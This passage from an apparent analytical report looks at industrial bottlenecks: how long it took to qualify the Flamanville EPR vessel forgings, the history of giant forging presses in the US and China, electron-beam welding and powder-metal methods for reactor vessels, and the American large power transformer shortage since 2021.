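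Laponche and Labrousse report that some people wanted EDF to wait for the new head, which they thought would take only a few more months. It arrived 25 months after ASN gave permission to commission the reactor in May 2024. EDF applied in July 2024 for permission to fit the head and received it in April 2026, according to *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2026-025339* (2026) from ASNR, which replaced ASN. EDF was to fit the head during an outage of almost a year starting on 26 September 2026, according to Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026). The outage also includes refuelling, major inspections and many modifications, so the new head does not account for all of it.

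### How much of the delay was avoidable

Clearing the vessel took just over 11 years from ASN's reminder in July 2007. Most of that time went on paperwork and review:

| Stage | Dates | Length | Main activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding which tests were necessary | July 2007 to 2012 | about 5 years | files and correspondence |
| Preparing and running the first tests | 2012 to end of 2014 | 2 to 3 years | planning and physical tests |
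| Agreeing how to demonstrate toughness | end of 2014 to December 2015 | about 1 year | review |
| Testing the three domes | 2016 | about 1 year | physical tests |
| Checking the results and consulting the public | December 2016 to October 2017 | 10 months | review |
| Granting the formal authorisation | October 2017 to October 2018 | 12 months | legal procedure and review |

Physical tests took at most about four of the 11 years, even counting all of the second stage as testing. Creusot had a press and a long record of nuclear work, but for years nobody could be sure that its EPR domes were usable. Counts of installed presses, like the one in the previous section, therefore overstate what a buyer can rely on.

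A better-run forge could have avoided much of this delay. Areva found the carbon-rich zone with a portable spectrometer, which measures the composition of steel from the light the metal gives off when vaporised. Its error is 10% to 15%, so a carbon reading of 0.314% would have been clearly above the 0.22% limit. A surface check in 2007 would probably have revealed the problem before Creusot made the other three domes. Better models of how ingots solidify could also help a forge work out how much of each ingot to cut off.

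AI systems could speed up the desk work, such as comparing thousands of manufacturing files. But when two values in an old record conflict, software can't always determine which one is right. At Flamanville, ASN had Areva repeat some of the original tests and inspections for this reason. Regulators may also be slow to accept models in place of measurements. Areva simulated how the domes had cooled in the quenching tank, but ASN and IRSN gave more weight to physical tests.

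EDF agreed to keep samples of the carbon-rich steel at 375°C for about four and a half years to see how it would age over 60 years. Nobody had studied ageing in such heavily segregated vessel steel, so ASN and IRSN wanted to be sure the high temperature did not distort the result, and EDF agreed to keep a second batch at 350°C for about 17 years. More computing power won't shorten either test, but neither held up the reactor, because ASN authorised the vessel on the existing evidence and let the ageing tests continue.

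The 2016 testing and the review that followed took just under two years in total. Qualifying a difficult new forging would probably take about as long if the maker starts promptly and keeps good records. Each process needs the full programme only once, and production can continue in the meantime if the buyer accepts the risk. That risk grows with output. A forge that made ten sets a year and discovered a fault like Creusot's after two years would have 20 suspect sets, some of them already welded into vessels.

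## New heavy presses, and methods that do without them

The first government-funded giant presses started work about two to three years after approval, both for the US Air Force in the 1950s and in China in the 2000s. The Americans, who had practised on smaller presses, learned to use the giant ones quickly, while the Chinese forges, whose parts had to meet nuclear standards, took longer. Engineers have also developed ways to build thick vessels from smaller forgings or metal powder, which would make the largest presses less important, but the nuclear industry has barely used these methods for reactor vessels.

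### The Heavy Press Program

In 1942 American investigators began examining wrecked German aircraft and found that wing spars, engine mounts and other parts had been made in one piece on enormous presses. American manufacturers machined or welded theirs. After Germany surrendered, the Americans took two 16,500-ton presses, but the Soviet Union took the largest, a 33,000-ton press, and started building a 55,000-ton press that the Germans had designed, according to Time's *Production Secret Weapon*. (These are short tons, about 0.9 tonnes each.) American planners feared that the Soviet air force would gain an advantage.

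A subcommittee of the House of Representatives approved $389 million for 20 presses, apparently in early 1952. Time's article is undated, but it refers to an issue of 24 December and gives mid-1953 as the expected start of production. The government cut the programme to ten presses in 1953. The U.S. Information Service's *Giant Forging Presses America’s Biggest Tools* put the programme's cost at $279 million in May 1955 and listed the ten presses below. The builders and actual starting dates come from later records.

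| Press (short tons) | Operator | Builder | First operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forging, 35,000 | Wyman-Gordon, Massachusetts | Loewy | February 1955 |
| Forging, 50,000 | Alcoa, Ohio | Mesta | May 1955 |
| Forging, 35,000 | Alcoa, Ohio | United Engineering | 1955 |
| Forging, 50,000 | Wyman-Gordon, Massachusetts | Loewy | October 1955 |
| Forging, 20,000 | none | unknown | went into storage unassembled |
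| Extrusion, 8,000 (two) | Kaiser, Maryland | Loewy | 1955 |
| Extrusion, 12,000 | Curtiss-Wright, New York | Loewy | due by the end of 1955 |
| Extrusion, 8,000 | Harvey, California | Loewy | due in October 1955 |
| Extrusion, 12,000 | Harvey, California | Lombard | August 1957 |

The forging presses squeezed hot aluminium between two shaped dies, and the extrusion presses rammed it through an opening. The programme is good evidence of how fast engineering firms can build giant machines, but little evidence of how fast a new forge could make nuclear parts, because forging reactor vessel rings from giant steel ingots is a different job.

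Production began in February 1955, about three years after the subcommittee's approval, which was twice as long as the Air Force had expected. The last press, Harvey's 12,000-ton extruder, was due in October 1955 and started in August 1957. The presses were only part of the cost. An early contract with the industrialist Henry Kaiser, for two forging presses that are not on the final list, allowed $14 million for the machines and $17 million for the plant around them.

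The longest delay came before any of this, in the seven years between the end of the war and the approval of funding. Kaiser had been lobbying for the presses for two and a half of those years. A government in more of a hurry could have avoided most of the delay.

Learning to use the presses added little time, because the companies had started early. Wyman-Gordon had run an 18,000-ton press since 1946, about two years after the government asked for its help, and Alcoa had been experimenting with a captured German press. Aircraft designers had been preparing for two years, according to the U.S. Information Service, and Republic Aviation designed its F-105 fighter-bomber around the new machines. The first parts made on Wyman-Gordon's 35,000-ton press were wing spars for another fighter, the F-102. There was still more to learn, and a Lockheed manager who expected to save 5% to 10% on one bomber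 part at first thought the presses could reduce machining costs by 35% within five years.

A machine like the Alcoa press is hard to replace. Inspectors found cracks in the press in 2008, and repairing it cost $100 million and took until early 2012, about as long as building it had taken.

### China's nuclear forges

China's planning agency authorised large investments by three state-owned manufacturers in 2006. China First Heavy Industries had a 15,000-tonne press almost ready and started it at the end of that year. The larger presses at Shanghai Electric and China Erzhong followed in 2008 and 2009, two and three years after the authorisation. That is close to the American figure and about as long as Japan Steel Works needed for its second giant press at Muroran. Construction can be faster when the equipment is simpler. In Shandong, a Chinese contractor built a factory for large reactor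 modules in 11 months, according to the World Nuclear Association.

Most of the money went on other equipment. In 2010 Erzhong started up the world's largest press, an 80,000-tonne machine that cost 1.5 billion yuan. China First Heavy Industries spent 5 billion yuan on its expansion, which included doubling its output of molten steel. Shanghai Electric had spent 6 billion yuan on two sites by mid-2009.

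The forges then had to learn to make the parts. China First Heavy Industries poured a 580-tonne ingot for a turbine shaft in 2009. Early in 2010, a little over three years after China First started its press, the state company in charge of new reactor designs announced that the forge had qualified as a supplier for them. Erzhong started its press in 2009 and was cleared in April 2013 to make forgings for the new Chinese CAP1400 reactor's pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling water at a steady pressure. These approvals were for new and difficult designs, and the forges probably had parts for older designs accepted sooner. Two or three years of building plus three or four years of learning makes five to seven years, which agrees with the estimate by the head of Japan Steel Works that a competitor would need more than five years to catch up.

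China began making reactor vessels while its forges were still catching up with foreign suppliers. Dongfang Electric and Erzhong founded a company in Guangzhou in 2004 to assemble heavy reactor equipment. It worked closely with Japan Steel Works from 2006 and imported large forgings for vessels and steam generators under a contract signed in 2008, so its welders and machinists could gain experience on Japanese steel. In June 2009 it delivered the first Chinese-made vessel for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, with help from Areva. For its first AP1000 reactors, China planned to make only one key item of the reactor system domestically, the main coolant pipe. Doosan won the orders for two of the four pressure vessels and passed some of the forging work to China First Heavy Industries.

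Importing forgings is a sensible way to start, and other countries could do the same as long as suppliers have forgings to sell. In a worldwide build-up, the established forges would probably have full order books, so a newcomer would have to master forging and assembly at the same time.

Chinese factories expanded quickly once they had learned the work. Shanghai Electric's nuclear subsidiary could make 2.5 sets of vessels and steam generators a year in 2009, and the group put its capacity at six sets a year from 2012, which implies a doubling time of about two and a half years. China's total capacity more than doubled from its 2007 level, to about ten sets a year. Most of these figures date from the 2010s, so output today could be quite different. Doosan's 2026 contract for ultra-large steam generator forgings suggests that China is still short of some of the pieces that are hardest to make.

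Some people at the time expected the shortage to end quickly. *Reactor Vessel Forging Constraint Rapidly Disappearing*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, argued that suppliers were few only because demand had been low, and that pouring steel was "a pretty well known art". It listed companies in Japan, Russia, France, China and India that were expanding or hoping to enter the market, and predicted that Sheffield Forgemasters in Britain would join them within three years of getting a large enough press. The post's predictions about presses were mostly right, although Sheffield never got its press because the government withdrew the loan. The trouble with the Flamanville domes shows that pouring and forging large nuclear pieces was harder than the post suggested.

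### Welding thick steel with an electron beam

A manufacturer without a giant press can make a vessel from smaller pieces, but it then has to weld more of them together. Ordinary arc welding fills the gap between two thick rings with many thin layers of molten metal. Workers heat the steel beforehand to prevent cracks, stop to inspect the weld between layers, and heat the joint again at the end.

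Electron-beam welding joins the full thickness of the steel in a single pass. A gun fires a narrow beam of fast electrons that melts a deep, thin hole through the joint. As the ring turns, molten metal flows in behind the beam and solidifies, fusing the two pieces without added metal. The weak point is where the beam stops, because the hole can stay open there. Engineers solved this by gradually reducing the power while moving the beam in small oscillations.

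Air would scatter the electrons, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum. The simplest solution is to put the whole vessel in a vacuum chamber, but a chamber for a complete reactor vessel would be huge. A local vacuum system instead seals off and pumps out only the space around the joint.

Sheffield Forgemasters began research on local vacuum welding in 2015 and started a project to bring it into industrial use in 2019. It first joined two rings, each 3 metres across with walls 200 millimetres thick, in 140 minutes. World Nuclear News' *Sheffield Forgemasters claim welding breakthrough* gives the weld's length as about 10 metres, or roughly 7 centimetres a minute. In February 2024 the company completed a full-sized demonstration vessel for a small reactor, with the same diameter and wall thickness. According to Sheffield Forgemasters' *From Months to Hours*, it made all four welds in under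 24 hours and found no defects, whereas ordinary methods would have taken an estimated year. At the earlier speed, welding would have taken a little over nine of those hours, and setting up presumably took most of the rest.

The comparison with a year probably overstates the time saved. The Nuclear AMRC, a British research centre for nuclear manufacturing, joined two rings 1.8 metres across and 80 millimetres thick in an hour, and estimated that ordinary welding would need around 40 hours of process time. For a ring of the same diameter, *Electron Beam Welding*, by Gandy and Albert, gives seven to eight days by ordinary methods and less than a day by electron beam, including setup. Sheffield's joints were longer and thicker, each with perhaps three or four times as much steel to fuse. If the time grows in proportion, four of them would take three or four months by ordinary methods. Sheffield's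 figure of a year may include more inspection and heat treatment, or assume slower equipment.

The Nuclear AMRC and EPRI, a research institute funded by the electricity industry, aim to make a small reactor's vessel in under 12 months instead of about three years. Faster welding can provide only part of that saving. Their project also covers automatic cladding (coating the inside with stainless steel) and forming parts close to their final shape, which reduces machining.

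### Forty years of demonstrations

Engineers had welded thick vessel steel this way long before 2024. *A Portable 100-kW Electron Beam Welding System for Pressure Vessel Fabrication* (1982) describes shells that were also 3 metres across, one of them made of 135-millimetre pressure vessel steel. They met the ASME code, the American rules for pressure equipment, and the welders did not need a large vacuum chamber. Yet Gandy and Albert (2021) wrote in *Establishing Modular In-Chamber EB Welding (MIC-EBW) Capability for Thick Section Components* that local vacuum "hasn't quite gotten to where it should be". They preferred a chamber made of sections that workers can stack to fit the part. By 2026 they were listing local vacuum among the systems that industry could use.

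Low demand probably explains much of the delay. Western companies built few reactor vessels after the 1980s, so they had little reason to replace a slow method that regulators already trusted.

Frew and Gandy (2020) point out in *Approach to Codifying New Manufacturing Methods (e.g., PM-HIP, LPBF, EBW)* that the ASME code already permits electron-beam welding for nuclear pressure parts. However, the code still requires vessel steel to be preheated, and skipping this step accounts for a large part of the time saved. The engineers think preheating is unnecessary in a vacuum, because there is no moisture to put hydrogen into the weld. The industry also needs data on how the welds age under radiation. The American and British naval reactor programmes have such data, but civilian researchers were still producing their own. Training may be easier than expected, since operators of computer-controlled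 machine tools often adapt to the work better than welders do.

In July 2023 EPRI planned a project of about 30 months to settle questions about preheating, repair and inspection. EPRI's *Deployment of Heavy Section Electron Beam Welding (EBW) Technologies* (2023) asked for at least six funders at $120,000 each, or at least $720,000 in total. That is far less than a press costs, and a government or large buyer could easily have paid it years earlier. Gandy and Albert still listed all three questions as open in 2026.

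Commercial use of electron-beam welding is beginning. Kairos Power, an American reactor developer, used it in 2025 for the vessel of a test unit that contains no nuclear fuel. The manufacturer BWXT was commissioning the first American system for thick nuclear parts in Ohio, and planned to start welding several reactor-vessel rings with it in 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *British company pioneers new nuclear welding technique*, Sheffield Forgemasters planned a joint project with American and British partners to seek code cases, which are supplements to the ASME code that allow a particular method or material.

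### Pressing parts from metal powder

Hot isostatic pressing needs neither an ingot nor a forging press. As EPRI's *Advanced Manufacturing and Materials Qualification* explains, workers make a thin metal capsule in roughly the shape of the part, fill it with steel powder, draw out the gas and seal it. They then heat the capsule in a chamber of high-pressure gas, which squeezes it equally from all sides until the grains bond into solid metal. Finally, they machine the capsule off or dissolve it in acid. The part comes out close to its final shape, so it needs less cutting than a forging.

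Powder should also prevent the fault that affected the Flamanville domes. Each grain freezes almost at once, so carbon has no time to collect in one region as it does in a large ingot. But the part has to fit inside the pressing chamber, and Frew and Gandy list size among the method's main limits. Pressing whole vessel rings would require a very large chamber, which would be a rare machine, like the heavy press it replaced.

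The method is much further from use in reactor vessels than electron-beam welding is. In 2020 the ASME code accepted pressed powder for nuclear parts in only one material, 316L stainless steel. Vessels use a stronger low-alloy steel, which still needed a material specification, a code case, toughness data and proof that it could be welded reliably. Rolls-Royce (2023) told the American regulator that its previous applications were in stainless steel and that pressure vessels of low-alloy steel were a new development.

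Progress since then has been steady but slow. *PM-HIP Development and Production of Large Nuclear Components* (Gandy, Albert and colleagues, 2025) describes four years of work on vessel parts at two-thirds of full size. Researchers have also irradiated pressed and forged samples of vessel steel together in a test reactor. The pressed steel hardened more and stretched less before it broke, although its toughness was roughly comparable. Regulators will probably want more tests before they accept the material near a reactor core, but these results don't rule it out. For advanced reactors, which run hotter, Patterson (2025) set out a plan to run preliminary tests on several alloys and choose which ones to qualify only if the results looked promising.

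After ASME approves a new method, the NRC may also need to adopt it into American regulations. In February 2026 the NRC was still proposing to adopt the 2023 edition of the ASME code, with conditions. A manufacturer may therefore wait another two or three years after its method enters the code, unless the NRC agrees to consider the method separately.

These delays come mostly from low priority and slow procedure, and a determined government could shorten them. Radiation tests are harder to speed up because the samples have to spend time in a reactor, though several laboratories could test different alloys at once.

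### Smaller vessels, and more of them

Small reactors are the most practical way to avoid the largest forgings, since they don't depend on new rules for making steel. They also bring more companies into the market. Besides the seven large forging companies in the earlier table, the World Nuclear Association lists about ten others with presses of 10,000 tonnes or more, in Japan, India, Britain, Germany, Italy, the Czech Republic and the United States. Several of them can handle only ingots of 170 to 300 tonnes, and some would need nuclear accreditation. But a 3-metre-tall ring like those in Sheffield's demonstration would weigh only about 41 tonnes. Sheffield Forgemasters, whose 10,000-tonne press cannot make the largest EPR parts, says it can make the large forgings for small reactors.

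The drawback is that smaller vessels generally need more steel and more welding per megawatt, though the exact figures depend on the design. It takes about four small vessels to match the electricity output of one large one. A large vessel with an inner diameter of 5 metres and walls 25 centimetres thick weighs about 32 tonnes per metre of height. Four vessels of the same height, with the diameter and wall thickness of Sheffield's demonstrator, together weigh 55 tonnes per metre, or 1.7 times as much. They also need more than twice the length of weld at each joint, because four circles 3 metres across have a greater total circumference than one circle 5.5 metres across.

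The extra steel is probably manageable because more forges can share the work, but the welding, machining and inspection are harder to accommodate. Even *Demonstration of PM-HIP Production Methods for Small Modular Reactors*, written by people developing the new methods, forecasts "significant strain" on makers of heavy components, partly because naval and aerospace customers need the same factories.

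Small reactors would therefore benefit more than large ones from electron-beam welding. With ordinary welding, their orders could end up queuing at the workshop that assembles the vessels instead of at the forge. If the faster method is accepted, many more companies could supply complete vessels, and each could build the same design repeatedly after qualifying its process once.

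## Large power transformers and the shortage since 2021

Large power transformers have been scarce since about 2021, so they show the effects of a long shortage better than reactor forgings, whose boom ended too early. American buyers typically waited less than a year for a transformer before 2020, and about two and a half years in mid-2025. Manufacturers have announced a lot of new capacity since 2023, but several of the largest plants will not start production until 2027 to 2029. At least one broker blames the way utilities buy transformers more than a lack of factory capacity.

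### How a factory builds a transformer

Engineers first design the core, coils and insulation for the customer's voltages and load, and the factory orders materials to match.

Workers then cut electrical steel into thin sheets and stack them to form the core, a frame with upright legs. A transformer of 300 to 500 megavolt-amperes needs about 77 to 100 tonnes of this steel, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. To make the coils, other workers guide insulated copper conductor onto a slowly turning cylinder and add spacers that leave channels for cooling oil. Machines turn the cylinder and keep the conductor tight, but the coils differ from order to order, so much of the work is still manual. A crane lowers the finished coils over the legs, and workers close the top of the core and connect the leads.

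The insulation in the coils absorbs water from the air, which weakens it electrically, so the factory dries the whole assembly in an oven. In vapour-phase drying, a hot solvent vapour condenses on the parts and heats them, and a vacuum draws off the water. Virginia Transformer's *Transforming Energy for America* describes this method as faster and more even than drying with hot air. The company's plant in Rincon, Georgia, has three ovens of about 380 cubic metres each for its larger units.

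The tank has to be ready before the drying ends, or the coils start to absorb moisture again. Workers lower the assembly into the tank and fill it with oil. Virginia Transformer later drains the oil, applies a strong vacuum to remove surface moisture, and refills the tank with hot oil. The transformer then stands while the oil soaks in.

Engineers run the final tests in a high-voltage hall that imitates grid conditions, as AVEVA's *How to build a power transformer* explains. They check the voltage ratios, power rating and impedance. A fault found at this stage is expensive to fix, because workers may have to take the transformer apart to reach a bad coil. Prolec GE Waukesha's *Reliable Manufacturing Process* (2024), a manufacturer's training presentation, therefore covers quality at every stage from the copper conductor to the final test.

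To ship a large transformer, workers drain its oil and remove its radiators and its bushings, the insulated terminals that connect it to power lines. Railways normally carry loads of up to about 100 tons, and a large transformer can weigh two or three times as much, so it needs a Schnabel car, a special railcar for very heavy loads. The U.S. Department of Energy counted only about 30 of these cars in North America in 2014. Road transport needs a permit from every state on the route, and sometimes bridge inspections and road closures.

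### What limits a factory's output

Siemens Energy's new plant in Charlotte, North Carolina, should make 57 transformers a year at full capacity, according to a 2026 review by the law firm Foley & Lardner. If each transformer occupied a drying oven for a week, including loading and unloading, one oven could handle only 52 a year, so the plant would need a second. The same calculation applies to test bays. Ovens, test halls and heavy cranes are slow to add because they need a building designed around them.

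Labor is the first limit on production at many transformer factories. American manufacturers told the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), a group of executives that advises the US president, that a lack of workers was one of the largest obstacles to expansion. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) says some plants could produce more by adding a shift or working weekends if they could find the staff. The training is demanding, and some factories are in rural areas with few potential recruits.

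Other countries have the same problem. *Supply chains under pressure* (Banovic, 2026), an article in the trade journal Transformer Magazine, reports that 45% of respondents to a 2024 industry survey had unused capacity because they were short of staff. That figure doesn't show how much capacity was idle, so the extra output could be small. Still, it suggests that some of the quickest gains would come from hiring and training rather than from new buildings. AI could probably help most with design, since engineers already do that work on computers. Winding and assembly would need either more trained people or much better robots.

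Bought-in parts can also delay an otherwise finished transformer. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, reported two-year lead times for bushings alone.

### Lead times: averages and worst cases

Most figures for the average American wait come from surveys by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. News stories often quote the longest waits as if they were typical. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. It reached about 150 weeks later in 2024, according to Schwartz in *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*. By the second quarter of 2025 it had fallen to 128 weeks, ten weeks less than in the quarter before, according to Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske in *Mind the gap*. Generator step-up transformers, which raise a power station's voltage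 for the grid, took 143 weeks (144 in some reports of the same survey).

Few newer averages are available, and Foley & Lardner were still using the 2025 survey in 2026. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lower figures for 2026, with lead times above 12 months for most power transformers and above 24 months for the largest. These are minimums, so they don't contradict an average of more than two years. In November 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) still described American lead times as more than two years.

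| Period | Average or typical | Large units and longest quotes | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2020 | under a year | no figure | Banovic |
| 2021 | about 50 weeks | no figure | Wood Mackenzie |
| Spring 2024 | 115 to 130 weeks | 120 to 210 weeks | POWER Magazine |
| June 2024 | 2 to 4 years | 5 years at one American plant | NIAC |
| Later in 2024 | about 150 weeks | no figure | Schwartz |
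| Second quarter of 2025 | 128 weeks (step-up units 143) | no figure | Boucher and colleagues |
| 2026 | over 12 months for most units | over 24 months for the largest | Rystad Energy |

In May 2026 pv magazine reported an estimate from the accounting firm PwC that high-capacity transformers could take up to four years to arrive. Two months later the American lender CoBank put the wait for some grid equipment at three or four years, according to Foley & Lardner. The average wait is the better guide to how fast a whole country can build, but the worst case can matter more for a single project. *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026), an opinion article by a company president, describes completed transmission lines and substations left waiting.

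### Demand, prices and the deficit

American demand for power transformers rose 116% between 2019 and 2025, and demand for step-up units rose 274%, according to Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske in *Transformer troubles*. Electricity consumption grew by only about 7% over roughly the same period. Solar and wind farms explain much of the difference, because they produce less energy per megawatt of equipment. In an example from NIAC, a solar developer would need 5,000 megawatts of panels, and enough transformer capacity to handle their output, to produce as much energy in a year as a 1,000-megawatt conventional station running at 90% of capacity. Data centres, new factories and the replacement of old units added to the demand.

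Lead times more than doubled even though demand grew more slowly than the doubling every one or two years that "AI timescales" means here. The 116% rise in demand over six years is about 14% a year, a rate that doubles demand in a little over five years. Demand for step-up transformers grew by about 25% a year and doubled in just over three years.

Thomas and colleagues estimated that supply in 2025 fell 30% short of demand for power transformers and 6% short for the smaller distribution transformers that serve streets and buildings. If supply and demand for power transformers were in balance in 2019, the 30% gap means that supply, including imports, grew by about half in six years, or only about 7% a year.

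The 30% figure is hard to reconcile with the lead times. If buyers had ordered 100 transformers for every 70 that factories delivered, the backlog would have grown by about 22 weeks of output a year, and the average wait should have lengthened by the same amount. Instead, the wait fell from about 150 weeks in 2024 to 128 in mid-2025. Some of the estimated demand probably never became firm orders, because buyers postponed or cancelled projects or repaired old transformers. The deficit is better understood as a measure of what customers wanted to install than as a count of unfilled orders.

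The order books may also overstate real demand. According to pv magazine, some developers pay a premium for production slots before they have chosen a site. Banovic describes companies ordering earlier and building up stocks, which is sensible individually but lengthens the queue for everyone.

Prices rose along with waiting times. Between 2019 and 2025, the average price went up 77% for power transformers and 45% for step-up units. Steel and copper costs explain only part of the increase. Schwartz found that manufacturers' margins on power transformers had quadrupled since 2020, to about 20% of the unit cost, while prices had risen by 70% to 75% or more. By those figures, wider margins account for at least a third of the price increase. High margins are a normal result of scarcity and give manufacturers a good reason to expand, but they also leave existing manufacturers with less incentive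 to end the shortage quickly.

### New factories

Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to new or larger transformer plants in North America since 2023, according to POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. That article is also the source for most of the projects below. The information on Hitachi Energy's Mississippi plant is from Kowalski (2026), *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*.

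| Company and site | Investment | Announced | First output | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens Energy, North Carolina | $150 million, later $421 million | by June 2024 | early 2027 | 57 large transformers a year |
| Eaton, South Carolina | $340 million | February 2025 | 2027 | three-phase transformers |
| Hitachi Energy, Virginia | $457 million | by early 2026 | 2028 | largest American plant for large transformers |
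| Hitachi Energy, Quebec | CA$270 million | by early 2026 | no date | nearly triple the site's output |
| Hitachi Energy, Mississippi | $528 million | by September 2026 | 2029 | units of 10 to 160 megavolt-amperes |
| Virginia Transformer, Georgia | $40 million | by early 2026 | no date | 70% more output |
| HD Hyundai Electric, Alabama | no figure | by early 2026 | 2026 | 30% more American production |

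Not all of these plants will make large power transformers, which are rated at 100 megavolt-amperes or more. Eaton's factory will make smaller models, and only part of the range planned for Mississippi will be that large.

In October 2025, GE Vernova agreed to pay $5.3 billion for its joint-venture partner's half of the transformer manufacturer Prolec GE, and expected to complete the deal by mid-2026, according to Utility Dive. The purchase ends an agreement that had largely kept GE Vernova from selling transformers in North America, but it does not by itself add any ovens or test halls. Prolec GE was already spending more than $300 million on several sites, including a plant for medium-sized transformers in North Carolina.

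Asian companies are expanding at home as well as in the United States. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) forecasts new power transformer capacity in South Korea, as well as in the United States and Mexico, for 2024 to 2026. In India, the solar manufacturer Waaree paid about $21 million in September 2025 for 64% of Kotsons, a transformer maker that can produce 4,000 megavolt-amperes a year and is certified to export to North America, pv magazine reported. Rystad Energy expected nearly 200,000 megavolt-amperes of new capacity, about 50 times that of Kotsons, to start up in 2026, with the United States adding the most.

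A new plant takes about two to three years from announcement to first output. Siemens Energy had told NIAC about its North Carolina plans by May 2024 and expects to start production in early 2027. Hitachi Energy's Mississippi plant should take about as long, with construction beginning in late 2026. Bruno Melles of Hitachi Energy said that specialised factory equipment takes two to four years to obtain, which is consistent with these timelines. Builders can construct the factory hall while the equipment is on order, so in many cases the equipment is probably on the critical path.

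Faster construction would therefore help less than it seems. To open factories sooner, a company would have to order ovens, winding machines and test equipment before choosing a site, much as developers now buy production slots. If companies worldwide rushed to order, the equipment makers would have backlogs too. Enlarging existing plants is cheaper. Virginia Transformer expects a $40 million expansion in Georgia to raise output there by 70%, for less than a tenth of what Hitachi Energy is spending on its Virginia plant.

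Money is probably not the main barrier. At the original budget of $150 million, Siemens Energy's factory would cost about $2.6 million for each transformer it can make in a year. Large transformers sold for $2 million to $7.5 million in 2010, and prices have risen a lot since, so the factory would cost less than a year's sales. Even at $421 million, with no increase in output, it would cost $7.4 million per transformer of annual capacity, or perhaps one to two years' sales.

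Past losses matter more. According to NIAC, transformer makers that expanded during the American housing boom of 2004 to 2007 suffered badly in the 2008 financial crisis. Later investment brought four new or enlarged American plants for large transformers into production between 2010 and 2013. Before that, American factories supplied about 15% of the country's demand for units of 60 megavolt-amperes or more. In 2024 NIAC put the domestic share of large power transformers at 20%. The definitions differ, but the share did not rise much.

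Current plans are larger but still gradual. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030, according to *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, August 2026). If the increase starts from 2026, capacity would grow by about 11% a year, and at that rate it would double in just under seven years. American demand grew faster than that between 2019 and 2025.

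### Forecasts for 2030

Boucher and colleagues expect the American shortage of step-up transformers to shrink from more than 700 units in 2025 to 140 in 2030. Filling the 2025 gap with new factories alone would take about 12 plants, each with the planned output of Siemens Energy's plant. The forecast also assumes lower demand, with the United States building fewer renewable projects as government support declines.

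A study by Yury Dvorkin and Boyu Yao of Johns Hopkins University, published in November 2026, gives a less optimistic forecast. If demand stays high, the country will be almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years, according to Tuddenham's account of the study. A trade disruption that cuts materials from unstable trading partners by up to 70% would widen the gap to about 25%. If demand grows only modestly, there is no gap. In *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Gordon (2026) expects the shortage to last through 2030.

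The forecasts differ mostly because they assume different levels of demand, and data centres are the biggest uncertainty. Data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the shortfall in grid equipment, according to the Johns Hopkins study. They can also outbid other customers. Dvorkin expects manufacturers to serve whoever pays the highest premium first, which would leave small utilities waiting longest.

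Data centres could grow faster than transformer production for a while by buying a larger share of the output. They bought nearly 20% of what Prolec GE sold in 2025, up from 10% in 2024. If other manufacturers have a similar mix of customers, data centres could in principle obtain up to five times as many transformers without any new factory. Homes, factories and power stations would then get none, and any further growth would require more production. If the data centres also needed new power stations, the two would soon compete for the same transformers.

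### Do utilities cause their own shortage?

Patrick Tarver, who owns a small brokerage called Bolt Electrical, told POWER Magazine that "there is not a shortage." He said he could deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class within 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the first engineering drawings, and that others could too. In his view, utilities wait for years because their vendor lists, qualification rules and layers of management keep unfamiliar suppliers from reaching decision-makers. He also thinks the industry exaggerates material shortages to keep prices high.

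Tarver earns 12% to 15% on each sale, so he has an interest in persuading utilities to look beyond the big manufacturers. His figure also leaves out some of the lead time, because he starts counting once the customer has approved the drawings, while Wood Mackenzie's averages start when the order is received. A utility that had never bought from the factory would also have to complete a lengthy audit of it first. Utilities need to audit each supplier only once, so the audit is a weaker reason to avoid new suppliers in the fifth year of a shortage than in the first.

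Thomas and colleagues estimate that imports make up 80% of the American supply of power transformers. Imports could not have reached that share if utilities refused to consider foreign factories, so the lists are not closed to them. But the high share doesn't show that utilities consider new companies fairly, since many of the imports may come from foreign plants of the same large manufacturers.

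Waits in other countries are stronger evidence against Tarver. BloombergNEF found that lead times for large transformers had more than doubled since 2019, and Banovic describes similar increases across the industry. American purchasing rules can't explain a worldwide rise. They also can't explain why so many companies would invest in new factories if existing ones had plenty of spare production slots.

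Tarver may still be right about some ordinary substation transformers. Foley & Lardner note that lead times vary with the manufacturer, size and specifications, and that not every order takes more than two years. Rystad Energy's figure of more than 12 months for most units is a minimum, so it is compatible with his but does not confirm it. POWER Magazine found his account hard to verify without hearing from more manufacturers and buyers, and added that utilities have legitimate reasons for caution, including testing, cybersecurity and domestic content rules. A list of qualified factories with unsold production slots would be better evidence, but Tarver did not provide one.

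Purchasing methods affect who waits longest. Several manufacturers told NIAC that European utilities commit to purchases five to ten years ahead and have already reserved much of the available capacity. Most American utilities don't buy under long-term contracts, partly because they can't say exactly what they will need and partly because state regulators may object to the cost of extra stock. Schwartz describes a way around the first problem, in which the buyer commits to a number of transformers years in advance with only rough specifications, then settles the details 16 weeks before production starts. This moves one buyer up the queue but doesn't shorten the queue itself, although firm commitments also give manufacturers more confidence to expand.

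Standard designs could increase output. One large manufacturer told NIAC that more standardisation would raise production at its existing plants by "a significant factor". Engineers would spend less time on each order, winders would get faster with practice, and factories could automate more of the work. Kaufmann Electric, a German company that builds substations, uses one transformer design for about 80% of its projects, according to pv magazine. Interchangeable units would also make it practical to keep spares. Gordon thinks that would be very difficult with today's custom designs.

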